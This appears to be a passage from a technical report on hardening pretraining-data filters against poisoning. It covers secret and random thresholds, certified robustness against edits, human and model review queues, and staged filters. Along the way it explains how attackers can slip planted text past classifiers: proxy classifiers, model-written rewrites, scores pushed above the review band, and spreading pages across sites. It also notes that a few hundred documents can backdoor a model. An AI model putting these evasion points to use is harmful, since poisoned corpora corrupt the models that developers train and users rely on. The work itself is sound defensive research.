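Both groups doubt that secrecy can be relied on. Braverman and Garg call it impractical because some information is bound to leak over time. Ghalme and colleagues quote a warning that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. The warning comes from a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues that helped found the field.

An attacker may not need a leak to get past a pretraining filter, because public classifiers can stand in for the developer's private one. Even if the threshold is secret, published pipelines show which thresholds developers consider reasonable. Text that ranks in the top 5% on the developer's classifier would pass a top-10% cut-off or any looser one, so the attacker wouldn't need to know which applied.

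Braverman and Garg's stability argument also applies here. A secret threshold deters rewriting only if the attacker can't guess it. But a developer has an obvious reason to pick the threshold that gives the best benchmark results, and others can estimate it by running similar experiments. To stay unpredictable, the developer would have to choose a worse threshold at least some of the time.

Secrecy also makes research harder. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both relied on published pipelines to find weaknesses, and would have had more difficulty if the developers had withheld their thresholds. Outsiders would also be unable to check whether a filter discards text from some communities more than others.

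A random threshold can avoid much of this loss. The draws come from a random number generator that starts from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. A developer could publish everything except the seed, plus a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed, and reveal the seed after training. Outsiders could then rebuild the corpus exactly and check that the developer had used the promised seed. This would also help with commitment, since outsiders could detect a quiet switch to a fixed threshold. The next training run would need a new seed.

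In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A good key has so many possible values that an attacker can't realistically guess it, and its owner can replace it after a leak. A secret threshold is a poor key on both counts. If an attacker can narrow it down to one of twenty quality tiers, a blind guess is right one time in twenty, and a document that scores above the correct tier also passes the filter. Replacing the threshold is expensive because it changes the corpus.

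A seed meets both requirements, but it protects less than a cryptographic key does. The seed keeps an attacker from knowing which planted documents will get in. But if the filter makes a separate draw for each document, an attacker with 2,000 placements doesn't need to know, because about 400 will get in whatever the seed is. A private classifier trained on a different question would hide more, because the attacker couldn't tell which of two drafts scores higher or whether either passes.

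## Proving that a decision survives a number of edits

A certificate is a proof that a particular classifier's decision on a particular document will stay the same after any changes up to a certain number of edits. It holds even if an attacker knows everything about the filter, whereas secret thresholds and ensembles of public classifiers weaken as an attacker learns more about them.

An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one token. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other. The certified radius is the largest number of edits that the proof covers.

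### What a certificate asserts

If a filter rejects a page with a certified radius of 6, nobody can get that page admitted by changing six tokens or fewer. Seven edits might not be enough either, because the certified radius can understate how many edits it takes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) allows for an attacker who knows the classifier, the certification method and the source of randomness, and who has unlimited computing power.

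A certified decision can still be wrong. Suppose a filter admits a page that names Paris as the capital of France, with a certified radius of 1. The version that names Copenhagen is one substitution away, so the filter must admit that too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with sentiment, where replacing "loves" with "hates" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A certificate that covers one edit then forces the classifier to get one of the two versions wrong.

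A guarantee that a filter will still admit a document after edits can help an attacker. If the filter would admit a news article no matter which 40 words were inserted, it will admit the article with a planted 40-word comment underneath. So a developer worried about poisoning wants certificates that rejected documents will stay rejected after edits.

### An exact answer for averaged word scores

For a fastText classifier that uses only single words, simple arithmetic gives the number of edits a decision survives, because the document's score is the average of fixed word contributions.

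Take a rejected page of n words with an average of −z, and put the threshold at zero. The contributions add up to −nz. If no word in the vocabulary contributes more than +c, then inserting k words brings the average to at most

(−nz + kc) / (n + k)

This reaches zero only if k is at least nz/c. With invented numbers, if a 500-word page averages −2 and the strongest word contributes 6, an attacker needs at least 500 × 2 / 6 = 167 insertions. If the developer caps every word's contribution at 2, the attacker needs at least 500, which doubles the page's length. The bound covers insertions of any words in any order, including gibberish that an earlier rule would remove, so a readable page probably needs more.

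Substitutions help the attacker more than insertions do, because each one removes a bad word and adds a good one. If the worst words contribute −6, a substitution can raise the total by 12, and 84 substitutions might be enough. With the cap at 2, that number rises to 125. The cap therefore triples the guarantee against insertions but raises the guarantee against substitutions by only about half.

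A developer can find the exact number of replacements for any page by sorting its words by contribution, replacing the lowest ones first with the strongest word in the vocabulary, and counting until the total reaches zero. This takes barely longer than scoring the page. If the threshold isn't zero, the developer first subtracts it from every word's contribution. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* uses a threshold probability of about 0.033, which corresponds to an average of −3.37. Each inserted word then counts for up to 9.37 instead of 6, so a 500-word page that sits 2 below the threshold needs only 107 insertions to reach it.

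The same arithmetic shows how little a planted comment can raise its host page's score. Forty words scoring at most +6 each can lift a 1,000-word page over a threshold of zero only if the page already averages −0.24 or higher per word.

Many fastText classifiers also score pairs of neighbouring words, which weakens the guarantee. One inserted word breaks up an old pair and creates two new ones. If each pair can contribute from −6 to 6, an insertion can raise the total by up to 24: 6 for the word, 12 for the two new pairs and 6 for removing an old pair that contributed −6. The 500-word page now has 999 contributions adding up to −1,998, so the guarantee falls from 167 insertions to 84. A cap would have to cover the pairs as well.

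Capping would also lower the scores of legitimate pages that pass because of a few strongly typical words, so the developer would have to lower the threshold or accept losing some of those pages. How much good text this affects depends on how unevenly the classifier's weight is distributed across words, which a developer could check with one pass over a sample.

### Voting on thinned copies

This counting doesn't work for a transformer, because its score isn't a sum of word contributions. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the classifier as a black box and taking many votes from it. *RS-Del* adapts the method to sequences, such as text or computer code.

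The filter deletes each token in the document independently with probability p, then runs the classifier on the remaining tokens in their original order. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times with new random deletions. The vote share m is the share of these copies that the classifier rejects, and the filter rejects the document if m is at or above a cut-off v, such as one half.

To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose an attacker replaces two tokens in a rejected page, and we thin the old and new pages with the same coin flips. Whenever both altered tokens disappear, the thinned copies are identical and the classifier must give the same answer. With p = 0.9, this happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of copies. The answers can differ only in the other 19%, so the vote share can't move by more than 0.19.

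The same reasoning covers insertions and deletions. A token that is present in only one version makes no difference in the copies that lose it. This is why random deletion is enough to protect against all three kinds of edit, which Huang and colleagues admit may seem surprising. For r edits,

largest possible change in the vote share = 1 − p^r

Their own proof is longer and derives this bound using the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contain in the same order.

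A rejection with vote share m survives r edits as long as m − (1 − p^r) is still at least v. Solving for r gives the certified radius, rounded down:

r = log(1 + v − m) / log p

If 99% of copies vote to reject and the cut-off is one half, the radius is 6 at p = 0.9 and 66 at p = 0.99. Each copy of a 500-token page keeps about 50 tokens at p = 0.9 and about five at p = 0.99.

Stronger agreement among the copies would barely increase the two radii, which would be 6 and 68 even if every copy voted to reject. To get a much larger radius at the same cut-off, the developer has to delete so much of the text that the classifier judges each document by a handful of scattered words.

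The developer has to train the classifier on thinned documents, because a classifier trained on normal text usually does badly on them. The filter classifies only a sample of the possible copies, so it has to use a cautious estimate of the vote share, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. At the usual 95% confidence, up to 50 million of a billion certificates could be wrong. A much stricter standard reduces the radius only slightly when the votes are nearly unanimous. With 4,000 copies that all get the same label, allowing an error probability of one in a million still gives a radius of 68 at p = 0.99.

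### Results on malware

Huang and colleagues tested the method on detecting malware in Windows programs, with bytes as the tokens. This is a natural test, since malware writers alter their files to escape detection but have to keep them working. On the Sleipnir2 dataset, the classifier without smoothing was 98.9% accurate.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius, in bytes | Highest radius the formula allows |
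|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The last column gives the limit on the radius, calculated from the formula with a unanimous vote and a cut-off of one half. The median radius in every row is at or just below this limit, so a better classifier could hardly have raised it. Certified accuracy at 128 bytes, the share of files that the classifier gets right with a radius of at least 128 bytes, was 91%. Certifying a file took on the order of a thousand queries, whereas testing every possible file within 128 bytes of it would take more than 10^308.

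A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of the typical file, but it can matter for malware because short byte patterns trigger many detection rules. In a sample the researchers checked, 83% of rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Accuracy fell faster on their second dataset, VTFeed, where deleting 97% of bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 92.1% and gave a median radius of only 22 bytes.

Moving the cut-off gave a median radius of up to 582 bytes for malicious files with the same overall accuracy. Under the formula, a radius of 582 at 99.5% deletion is possible only if v is about 0.05 or lower, so the detector flags a file when as few as one copy in twenty looks malicious. A data filter could favour rejections in the same way, but a good page would then pass only if nearly all of its copies looked good.

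### Results on text

The most relevant text results come from *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to more than two classes and deleted whole words. Its experiments used RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, with 1,000 thinned copies for each decision and another 4,000 for the radius.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy and median radius, 90% deleted | Accuracy and median radius, 99% deleted |
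|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 words | 25.1%, 0 words |
| Film review sentiment | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 words | 68.0%, 6 words |
| Spam email | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 words | 84.2%, 25 words |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 words | 86.9%, 19 words |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 words | 85.8%, 16 words |

With 90% of words deleted, spam detection loses almost no accuracy and reaches the highest radius the formula allows. With 99% deleted, the formula allows a radius of up to 68, but no task gets near it because the votes are too divided. At that rate, a 38-word news item has less than half a word left on average, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics. Spam emails have about two words left, and the classifier still gets 84% of them right.

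Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how widely the evidence is spread through the text. One adjective can settle the sentiment of a review, while signs of fake news tend to run through the whole text. Pretraining classifiers measure quality mostly by style and vocabulary, so quality filtering probably behaves more like the news and spam tasks. Web pages are also often longer than these texts, which would help. But a developer can't work out the clean loss from a small fall in accuracy, because accuracy counts mistakes in both directions.

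Smoothing also helps against attacks that make more edits than the certificate covers. One attack replaces important words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. On film reviews, it cut the undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 8.0%, while the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 54.0%. On satirical news, the undefended classifier fell from 95.5% to 50.7% and the smoothed one from 93.2% to 83.5%. These results are weaker evidence than the certificates, because the researchers stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. A smoothed classifier takes longer to query, so an attacker with more time might do better.

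#### Certificates for replaced words

Earlier certificates for text covered only word replacement. Jia and colleagues (2019), among the first according to Huang and colleagues, allowed each word to be replaced by a synonym. Their method calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce under any combination of synonyms, then checks whether the decision is the same across the final range. SAFER (2020) instead has the classifier label copies of the text with random synonyms swapped in and takes a vote, so it works with any classifier.

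RanMASK, from 2023, hides random words behind a blank, and its guarantee holds whatever words an attacker substitutes, up to a certified number of replacements. It did about as well as CERT-ED on short news items and somewhat worse on the four tasks with longer texts. But its certificates don't cover insertions, and none of these three guarantees holds once an attacker adds a single word. A later framework, Text-CRS, is presented as covering insertions and deletions, but when Huang and colleagues converted its certificates into edit distance, the radius was zero for every text longer than two words.

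#### Deleting more from longer texts

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, because long texts tolerate more deletion. Its simpler version keeps about the same number of words from every text above average length. For spam email it keeps about 23, so a 1,000-word email loses 97.7% of its words and one of average length loses 90%. The proof is harder than for a fixed deletion rate, because an edit that changes the length of a text also changes the rate.

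This version raised the mean certified radius for spam from 5.0 words to 6.3, with almost no change in accuracy. A second version, which searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of lengths, reached 12.4 words with 96.9% accuracy. For unreliable news, it raised the mean radius from 4.9 words to 10.7, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 95.1%.

Huang and colleagues report that the improvement lets a typical certificate cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. Each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by a million or more, so a gain of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only about five more edited words. Against practical attacks, the simpler version was about as robust as CERT-ED.

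### No original to stay close to

All these guarantees cover edits to a particular starting text. That makes sense for malware, because the attacker has a working program and wants to change as little of it as possible. The attack tools in *RS-Del* make small changes one after another, so the number of edits roughly measures the attacker's effort.

Someone who plants a whole web page has no original to preserve. If a filter rejects the first draft, a language model can write another that makes the same false claims in different words. A rewrite in the style of Wikipedia, for example, can change more than 25 words. A certificate for the first draft does not cover the second. Huang and colleagues warn in *CERT-ED* that attackers may make many edits, and *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

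#### The margin rule

A developer can turn the guarantee around and apply it to admissions. Let a be the share of thinned copies that the classifier admits, and suppose the ordinary rule admits a document when a is at least v. The stricter rule admits it only when

a ≥ v + (1 − p^r)

Then no document below the ordinary cut-off can get in with r or fewer edits. When v is one half, the required shares are as follows.

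| Edits covered | Share needed, 90% deleted | Share needed, 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 7 | impossible | 0.57 |
| 50 | impossible | 0.89 |

The drawback of the right-hand column is that, with 99% of the words removed, the votes on many good pages are close to evenly split. A page that gets 95% of the votes when the classifier reads 50 of its words may get 60% when the classifier reads only five.

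The margin rule amounts to a stricter threshold, as is easiest to see with a fastText classifier that uses single words. Thinning adds noise to a page's average without shifting it in either direction. For a 500-word page whose word contributions have a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure), the averages of copies with 90% of words deleted have a standard deviation of about 0.27. To win 69% of the votes, the page itself must average about 0.13 above the threshold. The developer could instead raise the threshold by 0.13 and skip the voting.

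The plain threshold also comes with a better guarantee. If contributions run from −6 to 6, an exact count shows that a 500-word page that starts below the old threshold needs at least six edits to reach the new one. The vote-based proof guarantees only three, because it has to hold for every possible classifier and so doesn't rely on this one taking an average.

With a transformer the two rules wouldn't match exactly, but the developer would still lose good documents in the same way. The invented filter admits 600 of every 1,000 good documents and 40 of every 1,000 planted ones. If the margin rule lowers these numbers to 540 and 32, the clean loss is 6% and the effort factor is 40/32 = 1.25. The proof doesn't raise the effort factor, because it covers drafts that start below the cut-off and change slightly. If an attacker writes a new page that wins 80% of the votes, the page always passes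 the margin rule for two edits.

### A trillion classifications

Voting multiplies the computation needed for filtering. If a developer makes 1,000 thinned copies of each of a billion documents, the classifier has to run a trillion times.

This is conceivable with fastText, though there is little reason to do it, because the exact count of edits can be computed for a fastText classifier. At the speed Joulin and colleagues reported, half a million sentences a minute, it would take about 33,000 hours on one ordinary processor, or a day and a half on a thousand.

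In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues' transformer took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text on an A100 graphics processor to process 5,000 copies with 90% of the words deleted. At that rate, about 0.5 to 1.2 milliseconds per copy, 10^12 copies would take roughly 130,000 to 320,000 processor hours. Penedo and colleagues scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which is far more than a billion documents, in 6,000 hours on faster processors. A production system would surely run faster than research code, and the second version in *AdaptDel* already needs only 1.8 to 2.5 seconds per text. Even so, the voting would use a lot of computing time, which the filter is meant to save.

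The developer could reduce the work by voting only on documents that an undefended classifier has already admitted. If that classifier admits one document in ten, the total falls to a tenth. The filter could also stop early when the first hundred copies nearly all agree. Documents near the cut-off would still need many copies. With 1,000 copies, a document needs an observed share of about 0.71 before the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 0.69.

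#### One copy instead of a thousand

The filter can use much less compute by thinning each page once and admitting the page if the classifier accepts the thinned copy. It then runs no more classifications than an ordinary filter, and each one is on a shorter text. A page's chance of entry equals its vote share, so this works like a random threshold, except that the randomness is in the text instead of the threshold.

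The bound still applies, so making r edits raises an attacker's chance of getting a document admitted by at most 1 − p^r, which is never more than r × (1 − p). If each edit costs at least a fraction 1 − p of what an admitted document is worth to the attacker, editing a rejected draft can't make a profit. At p = 0.99, that fraction is 1%.

That gives the straight-line rule for random thresholds a proof that holds for any classifier, but the condition still fails when a language model makes rewriting easy. The filter would also randomly discard some good pages, including one in five of those with a vote share of 0.8.

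### Where a certificate could still help

Certificates are most useful when the attacker has to keep most of the text. A toxicity classifier is the clearest example in a pretraining pipeline. Someone who wants a particular hateful passage in the corpus may misspell or replace a few words to evade the classifier, but heavier changes would defeat the purpose. This resembles the spam task, where deleting 90% of the words hardly affected accuracy. A median radius of six words is modest, but it would rule out evasion by the smallest edits.

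Certificates also help against slightly altered copies of text that the developer has already rejected. If someone reposts a known poisoned page with five words changed, a certificate with a radius of 6 guarantees that the filter will reject it again. A search for near-duplicates of known poisoned pages would also find the copy, probably even after many more changes, and wouldn't require a new classifier. The certificate is better only for rejected pages that nobody has identified as poison, since the developer can't put those on a list of pages to search for.

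Deleting larger units of text might make the guarantee more useful. *RS-Del* points out that its method also works on chunks, such as whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. A text filter could delete whole sentences, and then rewriting an entire sentence would count as one edit. On a page of 25 sentences, a radius of 6 would cover rewriting about a quarter of the page. The copies would remain readable, though at p = 0.9 they would keep two or three sentences on average and about 7% of them would be empty. *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* both deleted single words, so it isn't known how accurate a classifier would be on copies with whole sentences deleted. The guarantee still wouldn't cover an attacker who rewrote all 25 sentences.

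The exact count is useful to developers who use fastText even if they don't change the filter. It takes almost no computing time, and it identifies the most influential words and the rejected pages that are only a few edits from admission. If a few words can push a page over the threshold, the developer can cap their influence and measure how many good pages the cap removes.

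## Sending borderline documents to human reviewers

A person with enough time can check whether a page is true, which none of the defenses so far can do, so a developer might have people read the documents on which the classifier is least certain. The developer chooses a range of scores around the threshold, called the borderline band. The filter accepts or rejects documents outside the band as usual and puts those inside it in a queue for review. Reviewers then admit or reject each queued document, and the developer adds their decisions to the classifier's training examples so that the next version makes fewer of the same mistakes.

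### When a page is worth a person's time

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, tells the developer how wide to make the band. It refers a case to a person when the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the cost of review. Let g be the probability that a document is good, R the cost of rejecting a good document, A the cost of admitting a bad one, and c the cost of a review. Rejecting the document costs g × R on average, and admitting it costs (1 − g) × A. Review pays only if it costs less than either, which happens when

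c/R < g < 1 − c/A

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the simplest case, in which both kinds of error have a cost of 1. If the review cost c is 0.2, reviewers see the documents with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. This assumes that reviewers are always right, so a developer should add the expected cost of their mistakes to c. The review cost can also vary by document, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a short page may be worth reviewing when a long one isn't.

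For ordinary web pages, the band of documents worth reviewing is probably empty. A reviewer who earns 20 dollars an hour and spends 30 seconds on a page costs about 17 cents per page. The amount a developer is willing to spend on computing to train on a page is a rough guide to what a good page is worth. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of removing hazardous biology from pretraining data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 million documents in some 15,600 GPU hours. At an assumed 2 dollars per GPU hour, that is 0.006 cents per document. For a model a hundred times larger, it would be 0.6 cents, still far below 17. Rejecting a doubtful page is therefore cheaper than reviewing it, however much harm a bad page could do.

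The calculation changes if good text is scarce, as in a language with few web pages, or if one decision covers thousands of documents.

Chow's rule also needs the true probability that a document is good. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule works badly when the estimates are far off, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class instead. Quality classifiers have a worse problem, because a false page that resembles their good examples doesn't count as doubtful.

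### The size of the queue

Suppose the band holds 1% of a billion documents. At 30 seconds each,

10,000,000 × 30 seconds = 83,000 hours

or 42 person-years of 2,000 hours. If three people read each document and take a majority vote, it is 125 person-years.

A billion documents is also small for a pretraining corpus. The main training set in *Deep Ignorance* had 500 billion tokens in 410 million documents. At the same average document length, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have about 12 billion documents, and reviewing 1% of them would take about 500 person-years.

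A reviewer reading at an ordinary speed gets through about 120 words in thirty seconds, so they would judge most pages by their opening. That may be enough to recognise spam, but checking whether a function exists or a baseball team is real takes minutes. At ten minutes per document, reviewing the 10 million documents would take more than 800 person-years.

An attacker can deliberately lengthen the review queue with junk pages that land in the borderline band. Every thousand such pages take more than eight hours of a reviewer's time.

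### Text that never reaches a reviewer

The main weakness of the band is that an attacker who raises a document's score past it never meets a reviewer. Take the earlier invented filter, which admits 40 of every 1,000 planted documents. Suppose that 30 of them score above the band and 10 fall in its upper half, and that another 15 fall in the lower half, where the filter would have rejected them. If reviewers wrongly admit 20% of the planted documents they see, the number admitted is

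30 + 0.2 × (10 + 15) = 35

and the effort factor is 40/35, or 1.14. Perfect reviewers would only raise it to 1.33. If the text is so fluent that reviewers admit half of it, 42.5 documents get in and the factor falls to 0.94. Review then helps the attacker, because people admit some documents that the classifier would have stopped.

Borderline review is mainly useful for recovering good text. Suppose the same filter admits 600 of every 1,000 good documents, including 100 in the upper half of the band, and rejects another 100 in the lower half. If reviewers admit 90% of the good documents they see, the filter and reviewers together keep 680. That is 80 more than the filter keeps alone, so the clean loss is −8%.

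These figures also hold only if the attacker doesn't react. If the attacker adapts by aiming for scores above the band, the effort factor returns to 1. Some documents score that high without much work, as a few did after the Wikipedia-style rewriting that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

Random audits avoid this problem because every admitted document has the same chance of inspection, whatever its score. But they are very unlikely to find something so rare. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that produced a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the chance that a sample of 100,000 includes at least one is

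1 − (1 − 0.0001)^250 = 2.5%

That sample takes 830 hours to read. For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, reviewers would have to read 11.9 million documents, which is about 50 person-years and slightly more work than the whole borderline queue. If they recognised only half of the poisoned documents they read, they would have to read twice as many. Finding one wouldn't reveal the other 249 unless the documents had something in common.

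Audits are better at detecting large-scale contamination. If reviewers find no poison in 100,000 documents, and would have recognised it, the developer can be 95% confident that the corpus contains fewer than about 30,000 poisoned documents. That would rule out contamination by a very large number of generated pages, but 30,000 is still 120 times as many as the backdoor needed.

### One decision for a whole site

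Reviewing whole websites instead of single pages makes much better use of a person's time. At the prices above, a 17-cent decision is worth paying for if it applies to at least about 2,700 pages.

Some of the poisoned and generated text on the web is concentrated on so few sites that reviewers can remove it site by site. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 495 distinct documents from a single Nepenthes tarpit. Zhang and colleagues also found 4,353 from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine. A reviewer could remove all 4,353 by blocking both sites, but these are the developer's documentation and code pages, so blocking them entirely would presumably also discard real documentation. Nepenthes runs under one path of a website, and a reviewer who notices this can block the path and keep the rest.

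Finding the right sites to review is harder. Zhang and colleagues extracted 173 candidate addresses from Reddit posts, kept eight that people had described as serving generated text, and confirmed such text in the archive for three. No post in their data mentioned the two Iocaine sites. Reviewers also can't cover much of the crawl by starting with the largest sites, since a sample of 1,904 Common Crawl responses came from 1,865 different hosts.

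If reviewers grouped documents by content, one decision could cover copies on many sites. This would work for a home-made tarpit in the same study, which served one of its pages under 13 addresses. It fails for Poison Fountain, whose text constantly changes: each defect that the annotators confirmed occurred only once in 2,000 documents. The phrases that recurred were real names, licence text and other clean material that the service had copied, so a search for them would mostly find legitimate pages. Zhang and colleagues also tried flagging code identifiers that were missing from a large reference table, but this wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine identifiers.

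To counter review by source, an attacker can spread documents over more sites. Poison Fountain already allows this, since its text appears under the address of every site that forwards crawlers to it. The attacker needs the same number of placements as before, so the effort factor doesn't change, but it leaves out the work of finding willing sites or creating new ones. Comments on other people's pages are even harder to remove, because the reviewer would have to reject the articles above them too.

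A site's approval can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired domains that the datasets still listed. A developer who approves sites therefore has to check whether they have changed owners.

### How well people judge

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

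kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Three members of Zhang and colleagues' team checked Poison Fountain's output for defects, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.92. The team then gave six language models the same definitions and examples, but the models' kappas with the human labels were only 0.16 to 0.57. The best model, Kimi-K2, agreed with the people on 80% of documents. It flagged 59.6% of the documents and the people flagged 68.0%, so they would have agreed on 53.5% by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.57.

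A model can get the overall defect rate about right and still flag the wrong documents. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of documents, close to the human figure, but its agreement with the human reviewers had a kappa of 0.48. The models best matched the reviewers on nonexistent functions and false facts, which a reader can check one at a time. All six models underreported broken logic and misused functions, which take reading the whole document to find.

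Even so, a model with a kappa of 0.57 could be useful in a filter. The published rates imply that Kimi-K2 missed about 21% of the defective documents and flagged about 18% of the others. As an extra filter on this material, it would give an effort factor of nearly 5 for defective documents, with a clean loss of perhaps 18%. The loss on ordinary pages could be different, since even the "clean" documents came from Poison Fountain. Most of the six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

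People are less consistent when they judge quality, because there is no fact to check. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), annotators scored documents for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5, and their scores were within two points of each other on 86% of documents. On the other 14%, the scores were at least three points apart, so with a threshold of 3, one annotator would admit the document and another would reject it.

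Models may be no worse than people at assigning subjective labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) had six people label 1,150 documents by subject, type, reasoning depth and education level. Each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) reports kappas of 0.79 and 0.60 between GPT-4o mini and each of two people on the quality of individual lines, but the people were deciding whether to accept the model's labels, which probably raised the agreement.

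Agreement with a model doesn't prove that either is right, however. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 documents for educational value using FineWeb-Edu's scoring instructions, with three students scoring each one. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most when a language model rewrote them, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. But if the gap were as large near the threshold, human reviewers would reject many pages that the model rates 3.

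#### From a trained team to a production queue

The kappa of 0.92 came from three researchers reading a few hundred documents, most of which were defective. A production queue would have many more reviewers, less time per page and hardly any planted text.

Training reviewers to agree takes effort. In *LLLMs* (2025), people rating research papers began with a kappa of 0.27 and reached 0.57 only after discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines. A borderline queue also contains the hardest cases by design. When *MUCH* (2025), a dataset of claims written by language models, dropped its least reliable labels, the kappa between two human annotators rose from 0.797 to 0.922. Reviewers would presumably agree less on a queue made up of the kind of item that *MUCH* removed.

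The rarity of planted text matters even more. Two reviewers who each catch 98% of planted documents and wrongly reject 2% of good ones would have a kappa of about 0.91 if 68% of the documents were planted, as in a sample like Zhang and colleagues'. In a queue of 10 million documents with one in 10,000 planted, each would catch 980 of the 1,000 planted documents but also reject about 200,000 good ones. Their kappa would fall to about 0.005, even though their error rates hadn't changed, because nearly all their rejections would be mistakes that they don't share. A high kappa on a balanced sample is therefore a poor guide to how reviewers will perform on a queue where planted text is rare, and a developer should measure both error rates separately.

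### Escalating to a stronger classifier

Another model can take the reviewer's place. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to keep a model from learning biology related to weapons. The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers. This stage lets most documents through and flags any that contain at least two of the terms. The second stage, a small transformer called ModernBERT, reads only the flagged documents and decides which to remove.

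The blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the main training set and 9.36% in the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of pretraining. The second stage cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in the smaller set, so the two stages removed 4.96% of its documents.

On test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was hazardous. The tests were deliberately difficult, with many harmless biology papers. But about a third of the test documents were hazardous, far more than in a web crawl, so a larger share of the flags in the crawl may be false. O'Brien and colleagues published no such detailed figures for the full two-stage filter, but they acknowledge that its false-alarm rate is probably high. For example, it removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic and a question about protecting software from copying.

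They trained a model for each combination of filters. The next table gives accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where lower is better, and on general benchmarks.

| Main training set | Final training set | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 39.66% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 29.90% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
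| Blocklist only | Both stages | 30.38% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 30.50% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 30.97% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Filtering lowered scores on hazardous knowledge by about nine points and changed the general scores little. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so it may be noise. The second stage seems to recover some general ability while adding back very little hazardous knowledge.

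Building and running both filtering stages used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. People couldn't have done this job, because reviewing the 34.5 million flagged documents in the main training set at 30 seconds each would take 144 person-years. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

A staged filter has the same weakness as a borderline band, however, since the better judge sees only what the cheaper one passes on. If the first stage flags a share r₁ of the unwanted documents and the second rejects a share r₂ of those, then compared with no filter,

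effort factor = 1 / (1 − r₁ × r₂)

With r₁ at 98%, the factor can't exceed 50, however good the second stage is. If the second stage catches 90% (an invented figure), the factor is 8.5. The 98% comes from documents whose authors weren't trying to avoid the blocklist. A blocklist works for a topic such as virology, but false statements about ordinary subjects have no special vocabulary to look for.

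### Language models as reviewers

A developer could skip the cheap first stage and have a language model read everything, at a price that depends greatly on the model. *LittleLearner* (2026), which selects text suitable for children up to about age eleven, estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu at Gemini Flash prices would cost around 46 million dollars. If a page averages 1,000 tokens, that is about 3.5 cents per page, still about a fifth of the cost of a 30-second human review.

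A small model that the developer runs directly costs much less. *propella-1* (2026) used a model with 4 billion parameters to label about 500 million documents for 18 properties in 3.5 hours on 3,936 A100 processors. Each processor labeled about 36,000 documents per hour, about 300 times as many as a person who takes 30 seconds each. At 2 dollars per processor hour, labeling a document costs less than 0.006 cents, about what O'Brien and colleagues spent on computing to train on one. At that price, Chow's rule no longer excludes reviewing ordinary pages, especially when the model being trained is larger and each page takes more computing to train on.

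Because of the estimate for Gemini Flash, *LittleLearner* used several cheaper stages instead. On two test collections, its filter removed nearly all the text above the chosen school level but kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable text. Its designers accepted that loss to get a sharp boundary. Most developers couldn't accept losing more than half of their good text to keep out a few planted pages.

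It is hard to tell whether the largest laboratories do anything similar. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

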